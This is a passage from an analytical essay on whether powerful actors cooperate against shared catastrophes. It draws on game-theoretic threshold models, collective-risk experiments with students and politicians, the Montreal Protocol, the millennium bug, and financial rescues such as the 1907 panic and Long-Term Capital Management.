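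Thomas Schelling, who won a Nobel prize for his work on conflict, told Barrett about an old speculation that beyond some number of nuclear explosions the atmosphere might ignite and kill everyone. People had joked that if anyone could establish the number, it would be a good idea to set off almost that many, because then nobody would dare to use a nuclear weapon. This would work only if governments knew the number, because if it might be anything from ten to ten thousand, each could tell itself that one more explosion would probably be safe.

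### Who moves first

Even when the condition holds, the players may not cooperate. If the other nine contribute nothing, the tenth can't reach 150 with his 20 units, so he contributes nothing too. Total failure is therefore always an equilibrium in this game. Fear makes a bargain stable once everyone expects the others to keep it, but something else has to create that expectation.

Barrett thinks treaties are well suited to this. In his example, six players have €40 each and a 90% chance of losing everything unless they contribute €120 between them. Under the treaty, each contributes €20 and keeps €20, but if one leaves, the other five contribute only €84 in total. The deserter can then supply the missing €36 and keep €4, or contribute nothing and have a 10% chance of keeping €40, which is also worth €4 on average. Either way, he does worse than the €20 he would have kept by staying.

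The threat works only if the five commit before the deserter does. If he first convinced them that he would never pay, they would do better to contribute €24 each and keep €16 than to risk almost certain ruin, and he would keep his whole €40. Barrett relies on the legal principle that treaties bind their members. That assumption is reasonable for a formal treaty but much less safe for rivals who have signed nothing, because a larger shared danger also lets each of them extract more by appearing reckless.

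### The number of players

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that the larger a group is, the less likely it is to act in its common interest, unless somebody compels its members or rewards only those who contribute. Each member of a large group gets only a tiny share of the benefit from whatever he provides, while a single member of a small group may gain enough to pay for everything himself. The United States would gain enough from the $400 billion package in the previous section to pay for all of it, but it has not done so.

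Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), a set of lecture slides on another of Barrett's papers, models how much cooperation a treaty can achieve without a catastrophic threshold. Suppose each of 100 countries can spend 1 to produce a benefit of 0.3 for every country, itself included. If all did so, each would gain 29. But only four countries will join a treaty. With four members, each gains 4 × 0.3 − 1 = 0.2. If one leaves, the other three would lose by continuing, so they stop and the country that left gets nothing. All four therefore stay. A fifth country gains 1.2 by staying out and only 0.5 by joining, so it stays out, as do the other 95.

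Barrett and Dannenberg's one-unit condition does not depend on the number of players, because a player who triggers the catastrophe loses X however many others there are. But the number does affect how much players can trust each other. If each player is 99% certain to do its part, the chance that all of them do is 90% for ten players but only 37% for a hundred. The review *Societal causes of, and responses to, ocean acidification* concludes that cooperation usually needs third-party coordination or government coercion, especially among many dispersed and anonymous actors. States have no government above them, but nuclear-armed states, major central banks and leading AI companies are few and know each other well. On Olson's argument, this is one of the best reasons to expect more cooperation from elites than from crowds.

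### Weakest link, total effort and best effort

The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that shared protection does not always depend on the sum of what people contribute. Suppose three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 9. Their protection is 16 if it depends on total effort, as it does with carbon emissions, 9 if it depends on the best single effort, and 2 if it depends on the weakest.

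Hirshleifer's example of a weakest-link problem was an island on which each family maintains its own stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so anyone who saves money by building lower than the neighbours floods his own house as well. That removes the usual temptation to free ride. But building higher than the lowest neighbour is pointless, so the whole island can get stuck with low walls. And if one family is too poor to build, the others have to pay for its stretch, much as richer countries helped poorer ones eradicate smallpox.

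Success in deflecting an asteroid depends on the best single effort. One capable country can do it, and would have good reason to even if nobody else paid, so the others don't need to be reliable. Things can still go wrong if several capable countries each wait for another to bear the cost, or if nobody trusts the one that volunteers.

Refraining from something dangerous is usually a weakest-link problem, because the least careful laboratory or company determines how safe everyone is. The five company heads in the previous section faced such a problem. It is harder than the sea wall problem in one respect, because a careless company may make money for years before anything goes wrong, whereas a family with a low wall gets wet in the next storm.

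### Rescue at the eleventh hour

Barrett's model treats a century of decisions as if they were all made at once, so it can't show when countries act. In *International Climate Agreements and the Scream of Greta* (2022), the economists Giovanni Maggi and Robert Staiger include time by having successive generations in many identical countries decide how much carbon to emit. Emitting more lets people consume more, but each addition to the stock of carbon does everyone a little harm, and civilisation collapses if the stock reaches a known level.

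Each country raises its emissions until the benefit of the last tonne equals the harm that tonne does to its own living citizens. With 100 countries, each ignores 99% of the harm to people alive and all of the harm to people not yet born. Greenhouse gases therefore accumulate until one generation inherits a stock so large that any further rise would be fatal. Each country will then cut its emissions if the others do, so emissions fall to what nature can absorb and the world survives without an enforceable treaty.

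The delay leaves the survivors much worse off. Maggi and Staiger cite an estimate that natural processes remove about 0.35% of the excess carbon a year, so a world at the brink could emit only that much each year, indefinitely. A treaty among earlier generations slows the approach to the brink and may even prevent the world from reaching it, but it does less than future people would want, because they take no part in the negotiations. Once the world reaches the brink, a treaty can at most help countries coordinate on preventing collapse instead of falling into the other equilibrium, in which everyone expects collapse and so nobody tries to prevent it.

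All this assumes that every country reaches the brink together. If low-lying countries reach it first, each faces its crisis alone, and the others' only selfish reason to save it is to avoid the cost of taking in its refugees. Maggi and Staiger find that some of the most vulnerable countries collapse under fairly mild conditions, and that even small differences between countries can be enough to cause this. A treaty saves some of them but not necessarily all. The powerful have less reason to act if others will be hurt first, just as they do when they can protect themselves privately.

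Other differences between players may matter less. *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues, 2020) models players who differ from one another and face a catastrophe at a temperature threshold. It finds that the threat of that catastrophe can still hold large coalitions together.

Belief in a last-minute rescue can also make things worse. In Maggi and Staiger's model, when each generation cares about its children, a country that expects everyone to share the burden at the brink has less reason to restrain itself now. The rescue also works only if people can see the brink and stop immediately. If a generation learns where the threshold was by crossing it, or needs thirty years to stop, being willing to do whatever it takes will not save it. The model supports relying on elites for dangers that are visible, threaten everyone at once and can be halted quickly,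 but fairly few dangers meet all three conditions.

### The Montreal Protocol

Negotiators can sometimes create a threshold at which losses jump, even when the danger has no natural one. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone layer that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Each country gained from using them and bore only part of the damage, which looks like an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set limits that tightened over time, and every country has since joined.

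It also banned trade in these chemicals, and in products that used them, between members and non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that every new member shrank the market left to those outside, until countries could hardly stay out. A simple model of this in the Bochum slides has 101 countries. Protecting the ozone layer lowers each country's payoff by a net 0.95, and each trading partner a country loses lowers its payoff by another 0.05.

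- If nobody else has joined, a country that joins loses trade with 100 others, worth 5, and pays 0.95 as well. It stays out.
- If all the others have joined, staying out saves 0.95 and costs 5 in lost trade. It joins.
- The tipping point comes when 60 others have joined.

The ban turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. The threat of a ban was believable because, without one, production could have moved to non-members and undone the members' efforts. Too few countries might still have joined at the start, so the negotiators had the treaty take effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Poorer countries later got money to help them switch.

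Barrett told State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University publication, that the Montreal negotiators got the treaty right almost from the start, which made the task look easier than it was, and that success was not guaranteed. The payoffs helped them. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth about $1.4 trillion, even if it acted alone. Montreal is good evidence that well-designed rules can make cooperation stable, but few leaders can have been personally afraid of the ozone hole, so we can learn little from it about self-preservation.

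Trade restrictions will not always work. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, find that tying trade to a shared goal creates, at best, a coordination game. A small group that stops trading with everyone else mostly hurts itself. CFCs were also a small part of world trade, so a trade ban was easy to threaten, whereas producing almost any traded good emits carbon.

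### The millennium bug

Barrett's example of a known threshold with an unknown loss is the millennium bug. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers might have read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. The date was known and couldn't be postponed, but nobody knew whether the error would cause a few wrong invoices or failures in banks and power grids.

The repair work was tedious. Organisations listed their systems, worked out which ones used dates, then corrected and tested them. Some programmers rewrote years with four digits. Others used a shortcut called windowing, in which a computer might read 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The consultancy Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion.

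Governments responded to the Y2K computer bug mostly by spreading information and pressing laggards to act. President Clinton created a council in February 1998 to coordinate American efforts, and a law passed that October shielded companies from some lawsuits over information they shared. Regulators inspected banks' progress, and listed companies had to report theirs. From 1999, an international centre with World Bank funding helped national coordinators exchange information. Russian officers sat with Americans in Colorado over the new year so that neither side would mistake a computer fault for a missile attack. The failures that followed were mostly minor. Barrett writes that we will never know whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the fears were exaggerated, and that his theory is consistent with either.

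The case is a weaker test of that theory than it looks. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model the threshold is an amount of effort, and although the date was certain, nobody knew how much repair would be enough. It probably mattered more that a bank with faulty software would be the first to suffer. For most organisations the private benefit of a repair was greater than its cost, so they had little temptation to free ride. The deadline did remove the option of waiting, which leaders have with most other dangers.

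### What the models take for granted

These models treat a country as one person. A leader who bears 1% of his country's costs and 1% of its losses would make the same choice as his country, because only the ratio of costs to losses matters. But suppose he bears the full political cost of a unit and only half of the loss. With a range of 10, withholding the unit saves him €0.95 and exposes him to an expected loss of €0.75, so he withholds it, even though cooperation is in his country's interest.

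They also assume that the players agree about what is at stake, and that nobody gains from getting ahead of the others. If withholding a unit also brought an advantage over rivals worth €0.60, the gain would rise to €1.55, more than the €1.50 at risk. Miller and Salamon disagreed about this when they discussed an AI race. No threshold can settle their disagreement, because the value of getting ahead depends on what the rivals want.

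Payoffs can also change as countries watch each other. Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found that countries' climate efforts tend to rise together, whereas simple free riding would lead each country to do less as others did more. He suggests that countries take each other's efforts as a sign that a green economy is worth having. If he is right, a country that moves early can make cooperation easier by showing that the costs are lower than people feared.

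Finally, the players must all believe in the danger and know that the others do. Suppose nine players are sure the threshold is 150 and the tenth is sure it is 130. He sees no harm in withholding his 15 units, because the other nine will supply 135. If they know what he thinks, they must either cover his share or give up. If they don't know, the catastrophe happens even though everyone wanted to prevent it.

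## Experiments with students, politicians and diplomats

Experimenters can make all participants believe in the same danger by writing it into the rules of a game. Since 2008, researchers have put thousands of students and online volunteers into groups that lose their money unless they reach a joint target, usually with climate change in mind. Probably few of these players have held any power. Politicians and negotiators have taken part in other experiments, mostly about bargaining and judgement. The evidence on how leaders would behave therefore comes from two sets of studies that barely overlap.

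### The €120 game

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, designed the game that most later researchers have adapted. As in Barrett's treaty example, six players start with €40 each and need to collect €120 between them. In each of ten rounds, each player can pay €0, €2 or €4. If the group reaches the target, everyone keeps whatever they have left, and if it doesn't, they may all lose it. The players in this study were students, and the risk of losing the money was 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

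Five of the ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one of ten did at 50%, and none did at 10%. The two lower risks are a poor test of whether people cooperate against smaller threats. A player who pays a fair share of €20 is left with €20. If nobody pays anything, each player ends up with an average of €4 at a risk of 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. So the groups facing a 10% risk were right not to pursue the target, and those facing 50% had little reason to. At 90%, half the groups failed even though success was worth five times as much as giving up and everybody knew exactly how much they needed.

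### When players don't know where the danger begins

Barrett's theory predicts that fear will keep a group cooperating if its members know where the threshold lies, but not if they don't. He and Astrid Dannenberg first tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference, but uncertainty about where the threshold lay caused cooperation to collapse.

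In their follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which this happens. They recruited 500 students at the University of Magdeburg for the ten-player game from the previous section, in which each player loses €15 if the group misses the threshold. Each player first proposed a target for the group and pledged a personal amount. Everyone could see these announcements and knew they were not binding. The players then paid once, without seeing what the others paid. When the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel picked it afterwards.

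Ten groups played under each condition.

| Threshold | Is the safe outcome stable in theory? | Groups that made themselves completely safe | Players who paid at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Yes | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Yes | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | No | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | No | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | No | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145-to-155 condition each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When the range was only ten units wider, no group escaped, so the results fit the predictions of game theory unusually well.

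In a questionnaire afterwards, players in the first two conditions mostly said they had used pledges to signal what they meant to pay. Players in the other three mostly said they had used them to get others to pay more. All the players were students recruited in the same way at the same university, so a number in the instructions was enough to change whether most of them pledged honestly. This is a reason to be cautious about judging leaders' characters by whether they keep agreements, because leaders who break a climate pledge may be people who would have kept it if they had known where the danger began.

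Fear did have some effect even where it failed to prevent the catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, compared the widest range with a game that had no catastrophe at all. Groups bought 49 units on average when there was no catastrophe, 77 when the threshold was somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when they knew it was 150. In theory the first two figures should both be zero. But 77 units protected nobody from a threshold that was at least 100. (The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the 500-student experiment exactly, so these appear to be the same games, not a replication.)

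### Warnings that arrive halfway

Leaders usually make a series of decisions over years, watching each other as they do, and may learn more about a danger as they approach it. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) included both features in a ten-round game for 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Each member of a group of six had $40, and a group whose contributions fell short of a threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups got a surprise warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, or to between $108 and $132.

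The average chance of escaping was:

- 90% for groups that knew the threshold;
- 42% for groups that stayed uncertain throughout;
- 38% after the vaguer warning;
- 61% after the more precise warning.

With ten groups per condition, the improvement from 42% to 61% was not statistically significant.

The 42% result looks remarkably good for groups that knew so little, but the rules helped. The experimenters' model predicted that selfish players in this position would pay about $11 between them, and the real players paid about $101. Seeing each other pay round after round probably encouraged them. The threshold was also more forgiving than the one in Magdeburg. Because its range started at zero and ended at $240, every dollar raised the chance of meeting it, and $101 gave a 42% chance, whereas a group facing a range that starts at 100 units has no chance until it has paid in 100.

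Even among the groups that got the precise warning, only two in ten paid the $132, or $22 each, that would have made them completely safe. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with an even chance of disaster. A player in such a group who pays $20 ends up with $20 half the time and $2 the other half, or $11 on average. In a group where everyone pays $22, each player keeps $18. Paying $2 less therefore left each player about $7 worse off on average. Perhaps a midpoint is an easy number for strangers to agree on. If negotiators do the same, they will treat the scientists' best guess as the target and leave no margin for error.

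A warning can also reveal that the threshold is closer than people thought. In a later experiment with 750 online players, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell told some groups of five halfway through that they would need about 150 tokens instead of about 100. The players then contributed much more. Yet only 28% of groups reached 150 after a vaguer warning and 36% after a precise one, compared with 28% of groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start.

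Part of the problem was time. A group could pay at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds. If it had paid 60 by the halfway point, which was sensible given what it knew, it then needed to pay 95 more to be sure of escaping under the precise warning. If one player paid 2 tokens instead of 4 in three of those rounds, the group would fall short. The precise warning did have a side benefit. All the groups that got it passed the old target of 100, compared with 80% of those that got no warning.

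Knowing the target didn't guarantee success here either. All the groups that knew from the start that they needed exactly 100 tokens reached the target, but only 64% did when they needed 150. Paying a fair share leaves each player with 20 tokens under the lower target and 10, worth £5, under the higher one, while paying nothing leaves an average of 4. Reaching a known threshold is an equilibrium in both cases, but people seem less willing to rely on each other when success costs three-quarters of their tokens.

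### Unequal players and private exits

Most of these games give every player the same money and the same reason to care. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, put half of their 240 students in unequal groups. A computer played the first three rounds of the €120 game for the students. In the unequal groups, it made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, so the poor players had €28 left when they took over and the rich players still had €40. The risk of losing everything was 50%. Some groups could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to pay.

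| Groups reaching the target | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues concluded that communication increases success dramatically, but forty groups are too few to establish that. If pledges made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 13 successes in 20 and 7 in 20 would occur about one time in nine. A gap at least as large as the one between 5 and 2, which is the evidence that inequality does harm, would occur about one time in three if inequality had no effect.

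Behaviour within the groups is better evidence. In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich paid €3.17 on average in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. The rich can't have been reacting to what others chose to pay, because nobody had chosen yet, though generous pledges may have encouraged them. By the end, rich and poor in the successful groups had paid about €20 each, including the computer's rounds. In the failing groups, the poor had paid €18.17 and the rich €12.83. When asked whether the rich should pay more in the rounds they controlled, 90% of the poor agreed but only 62% of the rich did.

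Poorer players are sometimes more accommodating than this. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, players started with between €20 and €60, and those with less carried more of the burden. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports that the poor contributed disproportionately.

Private protection may damage cooperation more than inequality of wealth does. In 2019, Jörg Gross and Carsten De Dreu published an experiment in which members of a group could solve a shared problem together or pay to solve it individually. The private option drew people away from the common one, so the groups wasted resources.

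A small change to the €120 game shows why this is tempting. Suppose the risk is 90% and each player could buy complete personal safety for €24, which would leave €16. Paying €20 towards the common target leaves €20 if the group succeeds and an average of €2 if it fails. A player should therefore join the common effort only if he thinks the group has at least a 78% chance of success, and groups facing this risk have often done worse than that. If one player leaves, the other five have to pay €24 each to reach the target, so they might as well leave too, though a player who started with less than €24 couldn't afford to. Powerful people who care about others may therefore still abandon a joint effort if they doubt their partners and can afford an alternative.

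### Representatives and holdouts

Leaders also spend other people's money while those people watch. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) divided groups of 18 into six "countries" of three. One member of each country played the €120 game on behalf of all three members, with the stakes and target tripled. After each game, the country could re-elect its representative or choose another. For comparison, people in other groups of six or 18 played for themselves. Every group played three games.

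The experimenters picked the first representatives at random. Even so, only 33% of the groups of representatives reached the target in the first game, compared with 60% of the groups of six who played for themselves, and the representatives paid significantly less. Apparently, acting for other people in their presence was enough to make ordinary players tougher.

After the first game, the representatives whom voters kept had paid less than those they removed. After the second, voters tended to elect candidates who had pledged to pay less than a fair share. Players who made fair pledges themselves mostly voted for fair candidates, while selfish players mostly voted for selfish ones. Those elected generally kept their pledges.

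These groups nevertheless got better at avoiding disaster. In the first game, the fair representatives made up for the selfish ones' shortfall in only 4 of 15 groups, but by the third they did so in 10. The fair representatives learned to pay more, while the selfish ones hardly changed. In 34 of 42 cases, a selfish representative who won re-election was selfish again.

Milinski and colleagues call this extortion. The holdout pays less than his share, and the others' best response is then to cover the shortfall. In one group of six, three players paid €44 between them and the other three paid €76, just enough to reach the target. The holdouts kept about €25 each and the others about €15. If the three who paid more had paid only their €20 shares, the group would have missed the target and those three would have kept an average of €2 each. In Barrett's treaty model, a country can use the same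 tactic if it can convince the others that it will never pay. The tactic made the outcome unfair here, but most of the later groups still avoided catastrophe.

The results even offer some support for relying on a few leaders rather than a crowd. When all 18 people played for themselves, fair players covered the shortfall in only 7 of 15 groups in the third game. However, the differences in success by then were not statistically significant. All these players had also been through two games in which a failure cost them only money, while leaders facing an irreversible catastrophe would have no chance to practice.

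In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti (2026) tested whether smaller, earlier disasters would make holdouts contribute. Groups of six students at the University of Nottingham played for £120, with a 90% risk of losing everything if they missed the final target. In two of the three conditions, a group that was behind schedule after rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 suffered an immediate loss. Each player lost either £1 each time, or £1, then £4, £8 and £16. Staying on schedule cost nothing extra, because all the money counted towards the final target. Yet 21 of the 30 groups facing constant losses and 18 of the 30 facing rising losses fell behind at least once. Players paid more just before these deadlines and less just after, and about as many groups reached the final target as when there were no early losses.

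The number of holdouts mattered more. About 35% of the 540 players paid less than their £20 share, and these holdouts paid about the same whether or not their groups faced early losses. The other players usually made up the shortfall, but they seldom could when four or five of the six were holdouts. One group with four holdouts survived because one of the other two players paid £28 and the other paid £40, which was all he had.

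The Max Planck Society's *'Extortionate' free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) describes extortioners as a fixed type who cannot be disciplined and who are probably about as common in real life as in the experiment. The experiment doesn't support this. Anyone who paid less than £20 was counted as an extortioner, even someone who paid £18, and the players had no way to talk to or punish each other.

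The experiment is also a narrow test of warning shots. The players knew the target and the final risk from the start, so they learned nothing new about the danger from an early loss. Outside the laboratory, a smaller disaster may matter mainly because it convinces people that a larger one is possible. But the result is evidence against the idea that losses alone will make holdouts contribute, at least while they can expect somebody else to.

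### Do people with power behave differently?

Someone who trusts elites could reply that students are the wrong people to test. A diplomat with twenty years' experience might see at once that everyone should pay $22, and know how to make that happen.

In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues published an experiment with 102 policy and business elites, who had on average 21 years of experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The elites played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept anything above zero. The elites rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, and the more experienced elites tended to demand more.

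Rejecting bad offers may be a good habit for professional negotiators, because future counterparts will hear about it, but it is riskier in a shared catastrophe. Many groups in the €120 game survived because fair players accepted an unfair deal. If experienced negotiators are less willing to do that, they might fail in cases where students would succeed. But a player who expects the others to refuse an unfair deal may not hold out for one. The ultimatum game can't show which effect is larger.

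People may also be more willing to accept unfair offers when the stakes are larger. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported on ultimatum games played in poor villages in north-east India, for sums ranging from a trivial amount to most of a year's wages. At the highest stakes, hardly anybody rejected even a low offer. If presidents respond the same way, they are more likely to accept an unfair treaty that keeps them alive than an unfair treaty on fishing rights.

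Politicians' behaviour also depends on whom they are bargaining with. Lior Sheffer and colleagues ran an ultimatum game with 1,100 sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany, Switzerland and the United States. In all five countries, the politicians strongly favoured their own party. This bias was about twice as large when they bargained with ordinary citizens as with other politicians, which suggests that professional relationships reduce partisanship but do not eliminate it. It is unclear whether this applies to leaders of rival countries, who have fewer such relationships.

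Politicians also seem prone to ordinary errors of judgement. In a 2018 study, Sheffer and colleagues gave standard decision problems to politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. The politicians were more inclined than other citizens to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and to prefer whichever option the researchers described as current policy. Both tendencies would hinder prevention, which often means abandoning a policy before it has visibly failed.

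There is little evidence on how negotiators respond to scientific warnings, and it is not encouraging. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, Valentina Bosetti and colleagues asked policy-makers and negotiators how much they expected the world to warm by 2100, showed them the forecasts of climate models, and asked again. They moved less towards the forecasts than European business students did. This may have been partly reasonable, since people who work on climate policy had probably seen such forecasts before. But Hurlstone's players responded to a precise warning that the experimenter had announced as a rule of the game, whereas real leaders can decide that the scientists are wrong.

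The best evidence that elites are much like everyone else comes from a 2022 study by Joshua Kertzer, who compared 162 pairs of treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and the public. The two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of them, or 12%. Chance alone would produce about eight such differences at the usual 5% significance level. Kertzer also found that many gaps between elites and the public in their views on foreign policy came from basic differences in the makeup of the two groups, not from special expertise.

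That is a good reason to doubt that leaders think in ways that experiments on students can't reveal. It is weaker evidence that the two groups think alike, because experiments on elites are usually small. Suppose researchers divide 100 politicians equally between a treatment and a control group and measure support for a policy. The margin of error on the treatment's effect is about 20 percentage points either way. If the treatment changed support by ten points among the public and 25 among politicians, the difference would probably not be statistically significant. So the other 143 comparisons must include some real differences that the experiments were too small to detect. The comparisons also don't show whether elites would keep a bargain that required sacrifices from them when breaking it could cause a catastrophe.

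### What small, short games leave untested

In the experiments on shared catastrophe, a player could lose at most a few tens of euros or pounds. The small sums probably matter less than how small the possible loss is compared with the cost of preventing it. In the €120 game, players give up half their money to save the other half. A president who could avoid nuclear war by accepting an embarrassing compromise would give up far less relative to what was saved, so these games may well understate how much leaders will cooperate against a danger they believe in.

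The experiments may also overstate how readily leaders would cooperate. Like Barrett's models, they leave out disagreement about the danger and the rewards of getting ahead of rivals. A whole game is over in one sitting, so players never have to pay for protection that will bring benefits only after they have left office. On the other hand, players have no time to write a treaty, appoint inspectors or build trust over several years, and most of them don't know who they are playing with. Central bankers who have met every other month for a decade are much better placed to cooperate.

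The politicians and negotiators in these samples are far closer than students to the people who would make such decisions, but they too are volunteers. Those who agree to take part may be more curious or more cooperative than colleagues who refuse. Even the 1,100 politicians were legislators, who vote alongside many others, whereas one or two people may be enough to order a missile launch or rescue a bank. The bargaining experiments with elites also involved no joint target and no common disaster, so they don't show whether six foreign ministers would reach €120 more often than six students.

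## Financial crises

Bankers and finance ministers have repeatedly faced disasters that threatened their own fortunes and careers. Unlike the students in the experiments, they mostly knew each other, expected to meet again and had far more than €40 to lose. If powerful people can coordinate against a shared danger anywhere, it should be in finance. Bankers and ministers have become fairly good at stopping panics but are still bad at preventing them, partly because the two tasks are different strategic problems.

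### Why a sound bank can fail

Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100 in a bank, which promises $105 to anyone who waits a year. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and has made loans that will bring in $9,000 over the year, but only $4,500 if it has to sell them today.

- If everyone waits, the bank will have $11,000, which is enough to pay them all $105.
- If everyone wants their money today, the bank can raise only $6,500. The first 65 people in the queue get $100 each and the other 35 get nothing.
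- The tipping point is 30 withdrawals. Beyond that, the bank has to sell so many loans that anyone who waits will get less than $100.

A depositor should therefore wait if she expects few others to withdraw, and run if she expects many to. This is a coordination game, and a false rumour can move depositors from one equilibrium to the other. In *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), which became the standard account, Diamond and Dybvig showed that ordinary deposits make runs possible even at healthy banks, and that a run does real economic damage instead of just revealing existing problems.

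Now suppose a central bank offers to lend the bank $8,000 against its loans. The bank can then pay every depositor today without selling anything, so nobody gains by withdrawing first. If depositors believe the offer, the central bank may never have to lend. Deposit insurance works in much the same way. A central bank in this role is called a lender of last resort. Its traditional rule, which comes from the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, is to be ready to lend without limit to solvent firms, against good collateral and at a penalty rate (Money and Banking, *Bank Runs and Panics*).

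The rule depends on the bank being solvent. If the loans will bring in only $7,000, someone who waits can expect $90 at most, so it makes sense to run whatever the others do, and whoever lends to the bank may not get all the money back. In a panic it is very hard to tell a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. If there is no central bank, or it won't help, other banks have to pay for the rescue, and each would prefer that the others pay.

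### Morgan's library, 1907

The United States had no central bank in 1907. New York's main banks belonged to the Clearing House, a private association that lent to members in trouble. Their rivals, the trust companies, mostly did not belong, and they kept cash worth only about 5% of their deposits, compared with 25% at national banks, according to Moen and Tallman's *The Panic of 1907*.

In October 1907 two speculators failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors ran on the banks linked to them. The Clearing House examined its members, declared them solvent, forced the speculators out and offered loans, and those runs stopped. But it refused to help the Knickerbocker Trust because the Knickerbocker was not a member. Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016) describes the Knickerbocker as the second-largest trust in the country. The banker J. P. Morgan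 also refused to help it, since his examiners could not establish in time whether it was solvent. The Knickerbocker closed on 22 October, and the panic spread to other trusts.

American Heritage's *A Lion In The Street* describes why the heads of those trusts were slow to act together, though they had good reason to. None of them would call a meeting, because each feared it would make his own company look weak. When Morgan called one, many of the men had to be introduced to each other, and the heads of the largest trusts said the troubles of the Trust Company of America were none of their business. While they argued, that company's cash fell from $1.2 million at one o'clock to $180,000 at a quarter past two. Morgan and two other bankers sent enough money to keep it open until closing time. The trusts agreed to contribute only late that evening, after the Treasury Secretary had offered to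 make government money available to them through the banks.

The next day Morgan told the city's leading bankers that the stock exchange needed $25 million within minutes, and they pledged it by 2.16 p.m. Unlike the trust presidents, these men knew each other and already had an organisation. Wealth and exposure to the danger were not enough to ensure help. John D. Rockefeller, who according to Liberty Street Economics had helped with other emergency measures, turned down a request to provide half of a $40 million fund.

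Morgan finally got the trusts to agree by tying their rescue to another one. A brokerage firm was about to fail, and U.S. Steel, which Morgan dominated, could save it by buying a smaller steel company. He let the trust presidents know that the purchase would go ahead only if they supported the two weakest trusts, and that without it no trust would be safe in the chaos that followed. This created a threshold, as the trade ban did in the Montreal Protocol. The Morgan Library & Museum says he had also quietly locked the front doors. It dates the trusts' pledge to the night of 3 November, while American Heritage puts the final settlement two nights later.

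Morgan, whose determination is often credited with the rescue, was 70 and semi-retired, and nobody could count on having another like him. U.S. Steel also came out of the panic owning a competitor. The rescue was only a partial success. Moen and Tallman report that the trusts lost more than 36% of their deposits, that industrial output fell by 17% in 1908, and that gold imports probably did much to revive the market.

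### The same building, ten years apart

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund whose team included two Nobel laureates. At the end of 1997, it had borrowed about $30 for every dollar of its own (Fleming and Liu, *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*). When Russia stopped paying its debts in August 1998, the fund lost 44% of its value in a month. If LTCM had defaulted, more than 75 trading partners would have sold similar assets at the same time. McDonough (1998), then president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that these partners might have lost several billion dollars and that some markets might have stopped working for days.

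On the morning of 22 September his staff brought in three firms, soon joined by a fourth, to look for a solution. That evening they met a wider group of the fund's investors and creditors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk and the Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999). The firms could not agree on how much each should pay. The next morning a group led by the investor Warren Buffett offered $250 million for the fund, but the offer lapsed at 12.30. By about six o'clock, 14 firms had agreed to put in $3.625 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The firms had their money back by the end of 1999.

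McDonough said that two firms declined to contribute, though accounts of the rescue often mention only the investment bank Bear Stearns. If all 16 firms had shared the cost equally, each would have paid $227 million. The 14 that contributed paid an average of $259 million. Each could afford that, and none wanted to let the fund collapse just to punish Bear Stearns, so the holdouts succeeded, like the selfish representatives in the €120 game.

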